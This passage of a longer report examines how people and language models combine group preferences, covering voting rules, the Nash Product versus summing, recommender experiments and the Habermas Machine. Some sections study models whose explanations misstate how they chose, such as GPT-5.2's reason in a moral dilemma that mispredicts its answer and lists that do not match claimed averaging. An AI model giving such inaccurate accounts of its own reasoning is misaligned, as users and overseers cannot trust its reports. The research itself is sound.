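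The assigned rules fit the students' choices well. For 42 percent of the students, the rule matched all 17 choices, and the average error rate was equivalent to choosing at random on 1.7 profiles. Hardly anyone used plurality, the easiest rule to apply, so laziness is unlikely to explain the results. The students also directed a donation to a Swiss political party on behalf of five citizens, and the rules inferred from the work tasks predicted those choices well. Samples of the general population in the United States and Sweden gave similar results.

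Ambuehl and Bernheim revised the paper in December 2024 under the title *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*. Its main conclusion is still that most people put more weight on preventing others' least-preferred outcomes than on enabling their most-preferred ones.

The students also seem to have treated rankings as clues to how strongly the workers felt. When the researchers removed an option a student hadn't chosen but left it in the rankings, the student's choice generally stayed the same. When they deleted it from the rankings too, choices often changed. But rankings are a poor guide to strength of feeling, since the gap between first and second place may be small or large. A study with numerical outcomes avoids this guesswork.

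### Adding utilities or multiplying them

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared two ways of combining such numbers, which they call utilities. The **Utilitarian Sum** adds an option's utilities across the groups, and the **Nash Product** multiplies them. Under either rule, the option with the highest result wins. If the groups differ in size, the sum weights each utility by the size of its group, and the product raises each utility to a power that reflects that size. With groups of equal size, the Utilitarian Sum is the same rule as ADD in the rating experiment by Waterschoot and colleagues.

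In one example, three groups of 33 people consider three health proposals. The numbers are the dollars each proposal would take off the average cost of a medical visit.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The Utilitarian Sum selects Proposal 2, which saves the most money overall but leaves one group with only $1. The Nash Product selects Proposal 3, because Proposal 2's product includes a factor of 1 where Proposal 3's has a factor of 51.

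Ranking options by the product of the groups' savings gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, which also shows why the product favours balance. Raising a group's saving from $1 to $51 adds 3.93 to the sum of logarithms, while raising it from $51 to $101 adds only 0.68. The Utilitarian Sum counts both $50 increases equally.

If every group values its favourite proposal at 101, its second choice at 51 and its last at 1, the Utilitarian Sum always agrees with the Borda count, because 51 is halfway between 1 and 101. The Nash Product agrees with a scoring rule in which s is log 51 / log 101, or about 0.85. That value lies in the near-veto range, so on such profiles the two formulas correspond to the two rules most common among the students.

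However, the Nash Product depends on where the scale starts. If every saving in the table were $100 larger, Proposal 2 would have a product of 101 × 201 × 201 = 4,080,501, and Proposal 3 would have 151 × 151 × 151 = 3,442,951. The Nash Product would then select Proposal 2 as well, although the differences between the proposals would be the same. Moore and colleagues treat the numbers as gains over the present situation and keep them at 1 or above. A group that wanted to multiply ratings from 0 to 10 would first have to decide what 0 means, since a single 0 would make an option's whole product 0.

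The formula lies between the Utilitarian Sum and a rule based only on the worst-off group, such as LMS in the rating experiment. A very low number for one group greatly lowers a proposal's product, but the other groups' gains still count.

### People and models on the same scenarios

Moore and colleagues asked people to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals for three equal groups. The proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or costs, or added years of life. In the main set of scenarios, called "Focused", every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. The researchers sampled 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed and 16 in which the rules agreed, and set aside five of the 16 because of ties.

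The participants were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had passed a chart-reading test, which only 20 percent of candidates did. Each participant saw a bar chart in which each proposal's total area equalled its sum, a three-dimensional chart in which each proposal's volume equalled its product, both charts, or neither. Each condition had 102 sets of answers.

The researchers then gave the scenarios to five language models: GPT-4 (June 2023 version), GPT-3.5, davinci-002, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. The models received only text, so the researchers replaced the charts with a written calculation of each proposal's area or volume. All five models have long been superseded, and the results show how models of that period behaved.

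The table gives the results for people and GPT-4 on the Focused scenarios. The four middle columns cover scenarios in which the rules disagree, and the last two show how often they chose the option that both rules select. Random guessing would score 33 percent in every column.

| Aid | People, Nash Product | People, Utilitarian Sum | GPT-4, Nash Product | GPT-4, Utilitarian Sum | People, rules agree | GPT-4, rules agree |
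|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 88% | 0% | 42% | 40% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 83% | 0% | 73% | 45% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 93% | 0% | 64% | 65% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 90% | 0% | 76% | 45% |

When the rules disagreed, people clearly preferred the Nash Product's choice. The preference was strongest with the area chart, even though that chart makes the Utilitarian Sum easier to see. Without a chart, people chose a proposal that neither rule selects in 29 percent of their answers, which suggests that many had trouble comparing nine numbers.

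GPT-4 favoured the Nash Product's option even more strongly and never picked the Utilitarian Sum's. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 2.1 were similar, choosing the Nash Product's option in 86 to 96 percent of cases. GPT-3.5 chose it in 42 to 74 percent. The smallest model, davinci-002, gave the same counts in all four conditions and did no better than guessing.

In the scenarios where both rules selected the same option, GPT-4 chose that option much less often than people did when the aid was the area calculation (45 percent against 73) or both calculations (45 against 76). There was almost no difference with the volume calculation or no aid. The gap partly reflects how much people gained from a picture of the areas, while GPT-4 gained little from the same information in words. GPT-4's figures come from only 40 answers per condition, and these repeat a much smaller number of scenarios with different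 stories.

GPT-4 scored 83–93 percent when the two rules disagreed but 40–65 percent when they agreed. If it had been applying the Nash Product, it should have done at least as well when they agreed. Moore and colleagues conclude that it was using some other computation to choose.

A preference for equal shares is one possible explanation. When the outcomes can only be 1, 51 or 101 and the groups are the same size, the two rules have different sole winners only if the Utilitarian Sum's winner gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, and the Nash Product's winner gives 51 to all three. A model that always chose the equal split would match the Nash Product in every such case without multiplying anything.

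The same habit would produce mistakes when the rules agree. Suppose one proposal gives the groups 51, 101 and 101, and another gives each group 51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum and the larger product, and it leaves no group worse off, but a model that selects for equal shares would reject it.

The second set of scenarios is consistent with this explanation. Its outcomes were random whole numbers from 1 to 101, so exactly equal splits were very rare, and GPT-4's rate of choosing the option that both rules selected was above chance in every condition. However, Moore and colleagues did not test for a preference for equal shares, and something else may explain GPT-4's choices.

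### A description of a rule is not an instruction to use it

Even when the prompt included the area calculation, which gave each proposal's total, GPT-4 never chose the Utilitarian Sum's option in cases where the rules disagreed. The prompts show that this was not a refusal to follow a rule.

The prompt is a request for the best compromise and includes the sentence "Whether one option is a better compromise than another is up to you." It also includes a remark that several parties may have to accept a slightly worse outcome to balance the group's desires, and advice to go with intuition when stuck. The area calculation shows how to find each proposal's total and lists the totals, but the prompt has no instruction to choose the largest. If anything, the remark about balance points towards the Nash Product's option.

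A printed reply from Claude 2.1 shows how a model could use the area calculation without treating it as a rule. The proposals gave the three groups 101, 1 and 1; 1, 51 and 51; or 1, 51 and 1. The first two proposals tie on the area calculation. Claude 2.1 noted the tie and chose the second, explaining that the aim was a compromise and that the second was more evenly balanced.

GPT-3.5 chose the Utilitarian Sum's option in 18 of 72 cases when given the area calculation, but in only one of 72 with no aid. Including totals in a prompt may therefore sway a model's answer even if the prompt doesn't ask the model to use them. With the aid, however, GPT-4 shifted towards an option that neither rule selects, rather than towards the sum's option.

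Moore and colleagues also ran a test that is much closer to asking models to apply a stated rule. They gave the models the same kind of scenarios, with no examples, and asked which proposal had the largest area or volume instead of which was the best compromise. Every model except the davinci model did well, including on scenarios where the rules disagree. GPT-4 could therefore find the Utilitarian Sum's winner when the question required it.

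Some correct answers came with faulty working. Moore and colleagues report many mistakes in multiplication and exponents, although the example they single out, 3.7 for the cube root of 51, is correct to one decimal place.

They interpret the results as showing that the models failed to recognize when a calculation is appropriate. That criticism makes sense if the models are supposed to reproduce human judgments about compromise. But a model that finds the largest area when asked for it, and a more even option when asked for a compromise, has not disobeyed, because it was asked two different questions.

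### What would show a lean towards compromise

To show that a model abandons an instructed rule in favour of compromise, a tester has to rule out that the model miscounted or confused one rule with another. Sorting wrong answers by the rules they match helps, but it can't fully separate these causes.

Pairs of profiles would help with miscounting. In Saari's profile of 15 drinkers, the 11 who don't rank C first all rank it second. In an altered version, those 11 rank C last.

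| Voters | Original profile | Altered profile |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| 5 | B, C, A | B, A, C |
| 4 | C, B, A | C, B, A |

Plurality elects A in both versions, with the same first-place counts of 6, 5 and 4. If a model miscounts first places, it should name C about equally often in both versions. If it names C more often in the original, the lower rankings must be affecting its answer, although plurality ignores them.

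The tester would need many such pairs. Suppose that in 14 pairs the model names C for only one version, and that in 12 of those it is the original. If the lower rankings made no difference, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would occur about once in 155 tries. A split of 8 to 6 would be very weak evidence that the lower rankings matter.

Rule confusion is still possible in that comparison, because C is the Borda winner of the original profile and a model that named C might have started a Borda count by mistake. The profile from Ambuehl and Bernheim in which four of five voters rank C first is better for excluding this explanation. Plurality, Borda, IRV and Copeland all elect C, so a model that names B when told to use one of these rules has not confused it with another of them. A miscount is also unlikely, since B has no first places and trails C by 8 points to 5 under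 Borda. The obvious rule that would elect B is the veto rule, and few people would expect a model to use it by accident.

The tester could also require the model to give the totals before the winner. If the model reported 8 points for C and 5 for B, stated that the highest total wins and then named B, that would be strong evidence that it had departed from the rule. The evidence would be stronger still if the model often made this error but never named C when a rule elects B.

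The same profiles should also appear in a prompt that asks for the best compromise without naming a rule. This would show how often the model chooses B when the choice is open. Among the students, the figure was 29 percent. If a model chose B half the time on the open question but never when told to use Borda, its preference for compromise would not be interfering with how it applies the rule. The tester should use realistic stories as well as letters, because a model might be more likely to override a rule when someone's last choice is a serious hardship than when it is just option A.

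The area test by Moore and colleagues has some of these features. The correct answer is the proposal with the largest total, but a more balanced proposal is also available, and the gap between their totals can be large, as with 203 and 153. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did well, which is evidence against a strong lean towards compromise in those models. But a question about areas may not elicit compromise the way a question about what a group should do would. Moore and colleagues also don't report how many of the wrong answers were the balanced option.

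STEER and the rating experiment provide less evidence because neither sorts wrong answers by voting rule. None of these studies shows that a model abandoned an instructed rule to reach a compromise, and none has the controls needed to rule that out.

### Neural networks trained to pick winners

Small neural networks that learn voting from examples often approximate the Borda count. Burka, Puppe and colleagues, in *And the winner is ... Chevalier de Borda*, trained networks on profiles of 7 to 11 voters, each labelled with its Condorcet winner. With five options, the networks chose a Borda winner on new profiles 94 to 97 percent of the time, a Copeland winner 88 to 89 percent and a plurality winner 69 to 76 percent. But Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, note that the networks came closer to Copeland with larger training samples.

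This is only indirect evidence about language models. The networks had a few artificial neurons, received each ballot as a string of ones and zeros recording its pairwise preferences, and had to infer a rule from labelled winners. Borda suits that format because an option's Borda score is the total of its pairwise votes, which a small network can learn to add up. A language model reads the ballots as text and is given the rule in words, so the networks' tendency towards Borda can't show whether a language model would follow an instruction to use plurality.

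## What models recommend to groups when no rule is named

Friends choosing a film may give a model everyone's ratings and ask what to watch, without naming a rule or mentioning compromise. A tester can calculate the winner under several rules and see which rules pick the film the model recommended. Two studies did this, one with small models in 2025 and one with much stronger models in 2026.

### Which rule the small models' lists resembled

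In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot and colleagues generated 1,500 fictitious groups of four users, with 25, 50 or 75 items to choose from. Each table therefore had 100, 200 or 300 ratings, which were random numbers from 0 to 100. Users and items again had only neutral labels.

The models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral NeMo and Gemma 3 (12 billion each) and Phi4 (14 billion). Each model had to give the ten best items for the group and explain how it had found them. The prompt did not name a rule.

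Waterschoot and colleagues compared each list with the top ten under ADD (highest total), MPL (highest single rating), LMS (highest lowest rating) and APP (most ratings above a threshold). They scored the lists with NDCG, on which a perfect match gets 1 but even a random list gets well above 0, as the last row shows. These are the averages for tables with 50 items:

| | ADD | MPL | LMS | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
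| Llama | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gemma | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Phi4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Random list | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

ADD was the closest match in eight of the 12 combinations of model and table size. Gemma's lists were closer to MPL with 25 and 50 items, and equally close to both rules with 75. Phi4's lists were equally close to both rules with 25 items.

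The resemblance weakened as the tables grew. Llama's score against ADD fell from 0.92 with 25 items to 0.77 with 75. Part of that drop reflects a lower chance score, since random lists also fell, from 0.67 to 0.41. Llama covered 76 percent of the distance between a random list's score and a perfect score with 25 items, and 61 percent with 75.

Because the rules overlap, a model that used only one of them would still produce lists that resemble the others. If each of 50 items had four random ratings, the ten items with the highest totals would include, on average, six or seven of LMS's top ten but only four or five of MPL's. A model that only added up the ratings should therefore produce lists closer to LMS's than to MPL's. The models' lists were closer to MPL's in all 12 combinations, even though random lists scored about the same against both rules.

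This comparison is rough, because NDCG also depends on the order of the items. Still, it suggests that the models favoured items with one very high rating more than summing the ratings would. As with the named rules, the reason may be that a high rating is easier to find than a total is to calculate. Most of the students in Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment instead leaned towards avoiding options that someone ranked last.

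Waterschoot and colleagues also compared the 242 groups with the most similar members with the 236 groups with the least similar. The models' lists matched the rules slightly better for similar groups, but the difference exceeded 0.05 in only 12 of 48 comparisons. All the ratings were random, so even members of the "similar" groups agreed little more than strangers would by chance. Friends who share tastes could get different results.

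### When sums and averages agree

Most explanations described the model's method as averaging the ratings. Waterschoot and colleagues labelled the explanations by matching keywords, and one explanation could get several labels. They checked the keyword matching by labelling 100 explanations by hand and found substantial agreement. The table gives the share of explanations with each label, first for 25 items and then for 75.

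| | Averaging | Undefined popularity | Similarity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21% → 74% | 76% → 23% | 26% → 75% | 15% → 6% |
| Mistral | 67% → 78% | 25% → 22% | 1% → 1% | 11% → 64% |
| Gemma | 74% → 79% | 24% → 18% | 5% → 1% | 27% → 26% |
| Phi4 | 97% → 94% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 1% | 28% → 46% |

The article's summary contrasts these claims of averaging with lists that resemble ADD, which uses sums, but the two methods produce the same ranking in this experiment. Every user rated every item, so each average was the item's total divided by four, which leaves the order unchanged. Waterschoot and colleagues make the same point when they discuss the results.

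Sums and averages can give different rankings when some ratings are missing. Suppose four friends each give one film a 7, and only one of them has rated a second film, giving it a 9. The first film has the higher total (28 against 9), partly because more people rated it, but the second has the higher average (9 against 7), based on a single rating. If a model recommended the first film and its explanation cited averaging, the explanation would be wrong. Tests of such explanations should therefore include tables with missing ratings.

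Some of the explanations did not match the lists well, even when the tables were complete. With 25 items, 74 percent of Gemma's explanations gave averaging as the method, but its lists scored 0.95 against MPL and 0.91 against ADD. Accurate averaging would have scored 1 against ADD. Arithmetic mistakes would lower that score, but they would not obviously leave the lists closer to MPL than to ADD.

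Llama's explanations gave averaging as the method far more often with 75 items than with 25, although its lists for 75 items were less like the result of averaging.

"Undefined popularity" covers explanations too vague to check, such as a statement that the items were well liked by the group. The prompt may have encouraged this vagueness by requiring an explanation that someone who knew nothing about recommender systems could understand.

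Claims about diversity are harder to interpret. The items had no genres or descriptions, so a "diverse" list could at most mean one that included different members' favourites. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models combined several criteria, and that this partly explains why their lists became less like ADD's on larger tables. More arithmetic mistakes would have the same effect. To distinguish the two, one could check whether lists whose explanations mention diversity are further from ADD's than the same model's other lists for tables of the same size, but the article doesn't report this.

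### Profiles on which ADD and LMS disagree

With random ratings, a tester can only tell which rule a model's lists resemble on average. Du's August 2026 preprint focuses on profiles where ADD and LMS have different winners, so each reply can be matched to one rule or the other. The two rules can disagree even when there are only two options.

| | First user | Second user | Total (ADD) | Lowest rating (LMS) |
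|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Option Y | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

X wins under ADD and Y wins under LMS. Choosing Y instead of X lowers the total rating by one point and raises the lower rating by three. The ratings don't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

Du tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 2,000 profiles, each with two users and five options. Half of the profiles used invented ratings, and the other half were built from MovieLens film ratings. Each half had 600 conflict profiles, and the remaining 800 profiles were controls.

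The models received the profiles under three conditions. The prompt either did not mention who should decide how to combine the ratings, reserved that decision for the users, or gave it to the model and asked for a brief explanation.

Du also tested whether the models could apply the two rules, ADD and LMS, when told which to use. All three models picked the right winner under both rules on all 250 conflict profiles. Since each model got all 500 answers right, its true error rate on such profiles is probably below 0.6 percent.

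These tables have only ten ratings each, whereas the small models that Waterschoot and colleagues tested began to struggle at about 100 ratings.

When Claude Sonnet 5 could choose freely, it picked LMS's winner in most conflicts, but this preference for compromise didn't affect how it applied ADD, at least on small tables of numbers. In each of the 750 questions that required ADD, another option had a higher lowest rating than ADD's winner, and no model ever chose it. A story in which the lower rating stood for a serious hardship would be a harder test.

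### Who chooses the rule

When the prompt did not say who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93.3 to 97.9 percent of conflict cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so least often. Du's counts imply that it gave no single recommendation on about 70 of the 600 invented conflict profiles and on 10 of the 600 film profiles.

When the users kept the choice of rule, the models almost never committed to an option. They explained that different ways of combining the ratings led to different options and asked which way the users wanted to use. Claude and Qwen did both in every conflict case, and GPT did both in 99.9 percent of them. When the users delegated the choice, all three models committed to an option every time.

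Du illustrates the pattern with this profile:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C wins under ADD and D wins under LMS. GPT recommended C when the prompt left the choice of rule open. When the prompt let the model choose the rule, GPT and Qwen picked C, but Claude picked D. When the users kept the choice, GPT linked one approach to C and the other to D and asked which to use.

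Most people who paste in a group's ratings won't think to say who chooses the rule. They will usually get a definite recommendation and may not learn that another reasonable method favours a different option. Adding a sentence to the prompt about who chooses is apparently enough to change that, though it adds another exchange.

Asking the users to choose a rule also has a drawback, because once the model has shown which option each rule selects, choosing a rule amounts to choosing the winner. In Du's profile, the user labeled "you" would want LMS, which selects an option they rate 4 instead of one they rate 1, and the other user would want ADD for a similar reason. A group can avoid this disagreement by agreeing on a rule before anyone submits ratings.

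Reserving the choice of rule for the users did not by itself stop the models from making recommendations. In the control profiles, where both users had the same favourite and still kept the choice of rule, GPT recommended an option in 100 percent of cases, Claude in 98.5 percent and Qwen in 82.8 percent.

The models differed much more when ADD and LMS agreed on a winner. Claude then committed in 65.3 percent of cases, Qwen in 20.3 percent and GPT in 1 percent. Asking can still be reasonable, because MPL may favor a different option. For example, if the two users rate one option 7 and 8, a second 10 and 2, and a third 3 and 9, ADD and LMS pick the first, but MPL picks the second. However, two friends who just want a restaurant recommendation might find GPT's question tiresome.

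Choosing a rule also involves deciding whose instruction counts. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that maximizes a weighted sum of several users' interests, where someone outside the model sets the weights. They tested whether models follow explicit policies, such as letting a senior person's instruction override a junior's, and left the general problem of combining preferences for later work.

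They also point out that the chat interfaces they tested have no separate roles for different users, so everyone's requests reach the model inside a single user's message. If one friend types in four people's ratings and adds "you decide how to combine them", the model cannot check whether the other three agree.

### What the models chose

When the prompt delegated the choice to them, the three models always picked an option, but they often picked different ones. The table gives the share of their picks that matched each rule's winner on the conflict profiles. For prompts that left the choice open, the shares cover only the cases in which the model committed to an option.

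| Model and ratings | Choice left open: ADD / LMS / neither | Choice delegated: ADD / LMS / neither |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, invented | 95.5% / 4.5% / 0% | 79.2% / 20.7% / 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, invented | 43.9% / 54.2% / 1.9% | 52.8% / 44.7% / 2.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, invented | 59.2% / 40.8% / 0% | 81.0% / 18.2% / 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, film | 55.6% / 44.4% / 0% | 58.3% / 41.7% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, film | 26.9% / 73.1% / 0% | 40.5% / 59.5% / 0% |
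| Qwen 3.6 Plus, film | 60.9% / 39.1% / 0% | 86.0% / 14.0% / 0% |

A model choosing at random among the five options would match neither rule 60 percent of the time. The models in the table did so at most 2.5 percent of the time, so they were clearly responding to the ratings.

The models did not all favour the same rule, though. When no rule was named, GPT nearly always picked ADD's winner on the invented profiles but did so in little more than half of the film profiles. Qwen's shares hardly changed between the two sets. Calling GPT "utilitarian" based on the invented profiles alone would be misleading. Results from another kind of task are no safer a basis for that label, even though Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* that most of 20 models favoured total output over equality when handing out work.

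The film profiles may involve different trade-offs from the invented ones. A model might give up one point of the total to raise the lower rating by three, but refuse to give up three points to raise it by one. Breaking the shares down by the size of the trade-off would show whether this explains GPT's change.

Delegation moved Claude and Qwen towards ADD with both invented and film ratings. On profiles where both replies matched one of the two rules, Claude's share for ADD rose by 8.5 points with invented ratings and 13.1 with film ratings, while Qwen's rose by 22.3 and 24.9 points, respectively. GPT's share fell by 13.8 points with invented ratings and showed no reliable change with film ratings.

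Delegation itself may not have caused these shifts, because only the delegating prompt also asked for an explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, argues that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. Models might favour ADD because "I added the ratings" is an easy reason to give, but that would not explain why GPT moved the other way. Du acknowledges the confound. Asking for an explanation in the other prompts too would remove it.

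Du also repeated some prompts word for word and presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurants or travel options. The table shows how often the model's pick changed.

| | Same prompt again | Restaurants | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

Switching to the restaurant version changed Claude's picks no more often than repeating the same question did. GPT's picks changed nearly twice as often with either story as with a repeated question, so about half of the 15 percent could be ordinary variation between runs. A group that asked Claude twice would get a different recommendation about one time in five, which is a good reason not to assume that a single reply is what the model would recommend every time.

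Du is the sole author of the preprint, and its experiments cover only pairs of users in single exchanges. The people who gave the MovieLens ratings weren't choosing films together, so the film profiles don't show how real groups disagree.

The profiles also assume that both users mean the same thing by each number. Suppose the other user in Du's example gives ratings twice as high as "you" would for the same level of enthusiasm. Halving that user's ratings lowers C's total to 5.5 and D's to 6, and D then wins under both ADD and LMS. The conflict in that profile therefore depends on treating the other user's 9 as equivalent to a 9 from "you".

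### Why a matching winner does not identify the rule

Du calls the picks "ADD-consistent" and "LMS-consistent". This cautious wording is justified because other rules can elect the same options. One is the Nash Product, which multiplies the ratings. Raising one of option X's ratings from 3 to 5 shows how the Nash Product can pick the same option as either rule.

| | Totals | Lowest ratings | Products | Nash Product's choice |
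|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 10 and 3, Y = 6 and 6 | 13 and 12 | 3 and 6 | 30 and 36 | Y, which also wins under LMS |
| X = 10 and 5, Y = 6 and 6 | 15 and 12 | 5 and 6 | 50 and 36 | X, which also wins under ADD |

A model that always multiplied would be LMS-consistent on the first profile and ADD-consistent on the second without using either rule. Over many profiles, it would appear to switch between them. A 53 percent share for ADD could therefore come from a model that steadily applies one rule that is neither ADD nor LMS.

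The repeated prompts give some support to this idea for Claude. If Claude had picked at random between the two winners, with odds equal to its shares in the table, its pick should have changed in roughly 40 to 50 percent of repeats, but it changed in only 20 percent. Something in the profiles, possibly the size of the trade-off, seems to have determined most of its choices, but it can't be identified from the shares.

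High individual ratings may also influence the models' choices. With two users, an option's total is its lowest rating plus its highest. When ADD and LMS conflict, ADD's winner has the larger total but the smaller lowest rating, so its highest rating must be above that of LMS's winner. A model that preferred high individual ratings would therefore favour ADD's winner over LMS's in every conflict. In profiles with five options, it would also sometimes pick a third option with an even higher top rating. Such picks were rare, but a milder preference for high ratings could still explain part of what looks like adding.

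A small change to a profile can help separate these explanations. If the other user's rating of C in Du's example is lowered from 9 to 6, C's total falls to 7, below D's 8, but C still has the highest single rating. A model that adds the ratings should then switch to D, while a model that picks the option with the highest single rating should stay with C. Multiplication favours D in both versions (16 against 9, then 16 against 6), so a model that picked C before the change wasn't using the Nash Product.

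A model's explanation of its pick can be useful if someone tests it. In the original example, GPT and Qwen justified C by its combined ratings, and Claude justified D by its higher minimum rating. Those reasons fit the picks, but a model could also choose first and then describe whichever rule fits.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test such explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models questions about health, business and ethics. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. An explanation that gives the real reason should make the predictions more accurate. The score is the share of the possible improvement achieved with the explanation. For example, if predictions are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the explanation has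 removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 0.3.

The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations helped predict how the models would behave. But 5 to 15 percent of them misled all five predicting models.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and acting to save them at the cost of four women's lives. It chose not to act, and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to act. Its explanation fitted the first answer but would have led a reader to predict the wrong answer to the second question.

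The same method would work on rating profiles. If a model says it picked C because C had the highest total, it should pick D once C's total falls to 7. Staying with C would be evidence against the explanation, but the model could also have added wrong, so a tester would need many such pairs. Such mistakes are less likely on small tables, where Du found that the models made no errors with ADD. That makes small tables good for testing explanations, although the results may not hold for larger counts.

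### Choosing a rule by predicted reactions

A group may reasonably let a model choose the rule if the model can predict which rule its members would find fair. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained a model for this purpose on people's judgments of recommendations to groups. Ordinary code first finds the recommendation under each of six rules. The model then predicts how people would rate each recommendation for fairness, satisfaction and agreement, and the system uses the rule with the highest average prediction.

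The training mattered because ordinary small models were bad at rating recommendations. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the fairness of the recommendations in the original survey at 0.55 on average, and their ratings varied widely. An untrained version of Llama rated similar recommendations at 1.82 on average, with much less variation. It rated nearly all of them as fair, so its ratings were little help in choosing between rules.

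Across 16 groups, the trained model chose ADD six times, a turn-taking rule called Fairness four times, LMS and MPL twice each, and APP and a majority rule once each. It chose MPL only for groups whose members had similar tastes, where a single high rating is less likely to hide someone else's dislike.

Waterschoot and colleagues then asked 284 people to judge the recommendations. Recommendations made with the rules the trained model chose averaged 0.82 for fairness, compared with 0.61 for always using the Fairness rule and 0.51 for always using ADD. The Fairness rule scored slightly higher than the model's choices on satisfaction, with 0.70 compared with 0.68.

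The differences in fairness between the methods were not statistically significant overall. The team reports a significant advantage over ADD only in groups split into two camps, and the study had just four of those. The judges were also outsiders looking at fictional groups. Someone who had to eat at the restaurant might judge a rule that favoured the other camp to be less fair.

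## Systems in which ordinary code counts the votes

A group can use a language model for some steps of a decision and ordinary code to count the votes. Ordinary code would not have counted 23 votes on 21 ballots, as ChatGPT did at Tennessee Tech. But it can only count the rankings it receives, and in several recent systems a language model produces those rankings or the options being ranked.

### The Habermas Machine

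Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that people with different political views can endorse. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on UK residents, usually in groups of five. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the steps that follow:

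1. A language model reads the opinions and drafts a set of candidate statements (16 in the 2024 experiments).
2. A second model, the reward model, predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft. These predictions give one ranking per participant.
3. A social choice function, meaning a voting rule, combines the rankings and picks the winning draft.
4. The participants see one or more winning drafts, vote if there are several, and write critiques. The system then repeats the process to produce revised statements.

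The 2024 paper identifies the function as the **Schulze method**, which uses the same head-to-head counts as Copeland's method and elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of wins, rating each chain by its weakest win. For example, if nine people rank three drafts, and A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, then A wins. A finishes ahead of C because the chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5. A also finishes ahead of B because its direct win has a strength of 6, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 5.

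*habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons for choosing the Schulze method: it resists strategic voting, and near-identical drafts don't affect one another's chances. The second property matters because a model that writes 16 drafts may well produce near-copies. A profile from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, with five voters and three colours, shows how copies can distort a Borda count. Green comes directly below red on every ballot, as a slightly worse copy of red would. Without green, blue beats red by 3 Borda points to 2, but with green, red beats blue by 7 to 6. The Schulze method elects blue with or without green.

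Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were other participants with instructions and a bonus for winning, not professionals. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that groups endorsed. That election includes both the predictions and the count, so the result doesn't show how much exact counting contributed.

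Counting votes exactly can't correct errors in predicting them. Suppose the reward model has an 80 percent chance of correctly predicting which of two drafts each participant prefers, with independent errors. If all five participants prefer the same draft, a majority of the predicted votes will favour it 94 percent of the time. If they split 3 to 2, the predicted majority will be right only 65 percent of the time.

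The reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters, but it predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that is now outdated. DeepMind had trained the reward model on participants' real rankings, whereas Gemini was only prompted. Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble explaining their views. If so, those people's predicted ballots would represent them less well but still count equally.

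In the 2024 experiments, the participants themselves ranked several of the machine's winning statements, which limited the effect of bad predictions. However, they never saw drafts that lost the simulated election. The system avoided exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts diverse. If all 16 drafts lean towards one side, the winner will too under any voting rule.

For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten. Each step would be easier to inspect, but the process could distort the result even if every count were correct. If every stage were a majority vote between two options, 216 of the 1,000 residents could decide the outcome (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters).

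### Generative social choice

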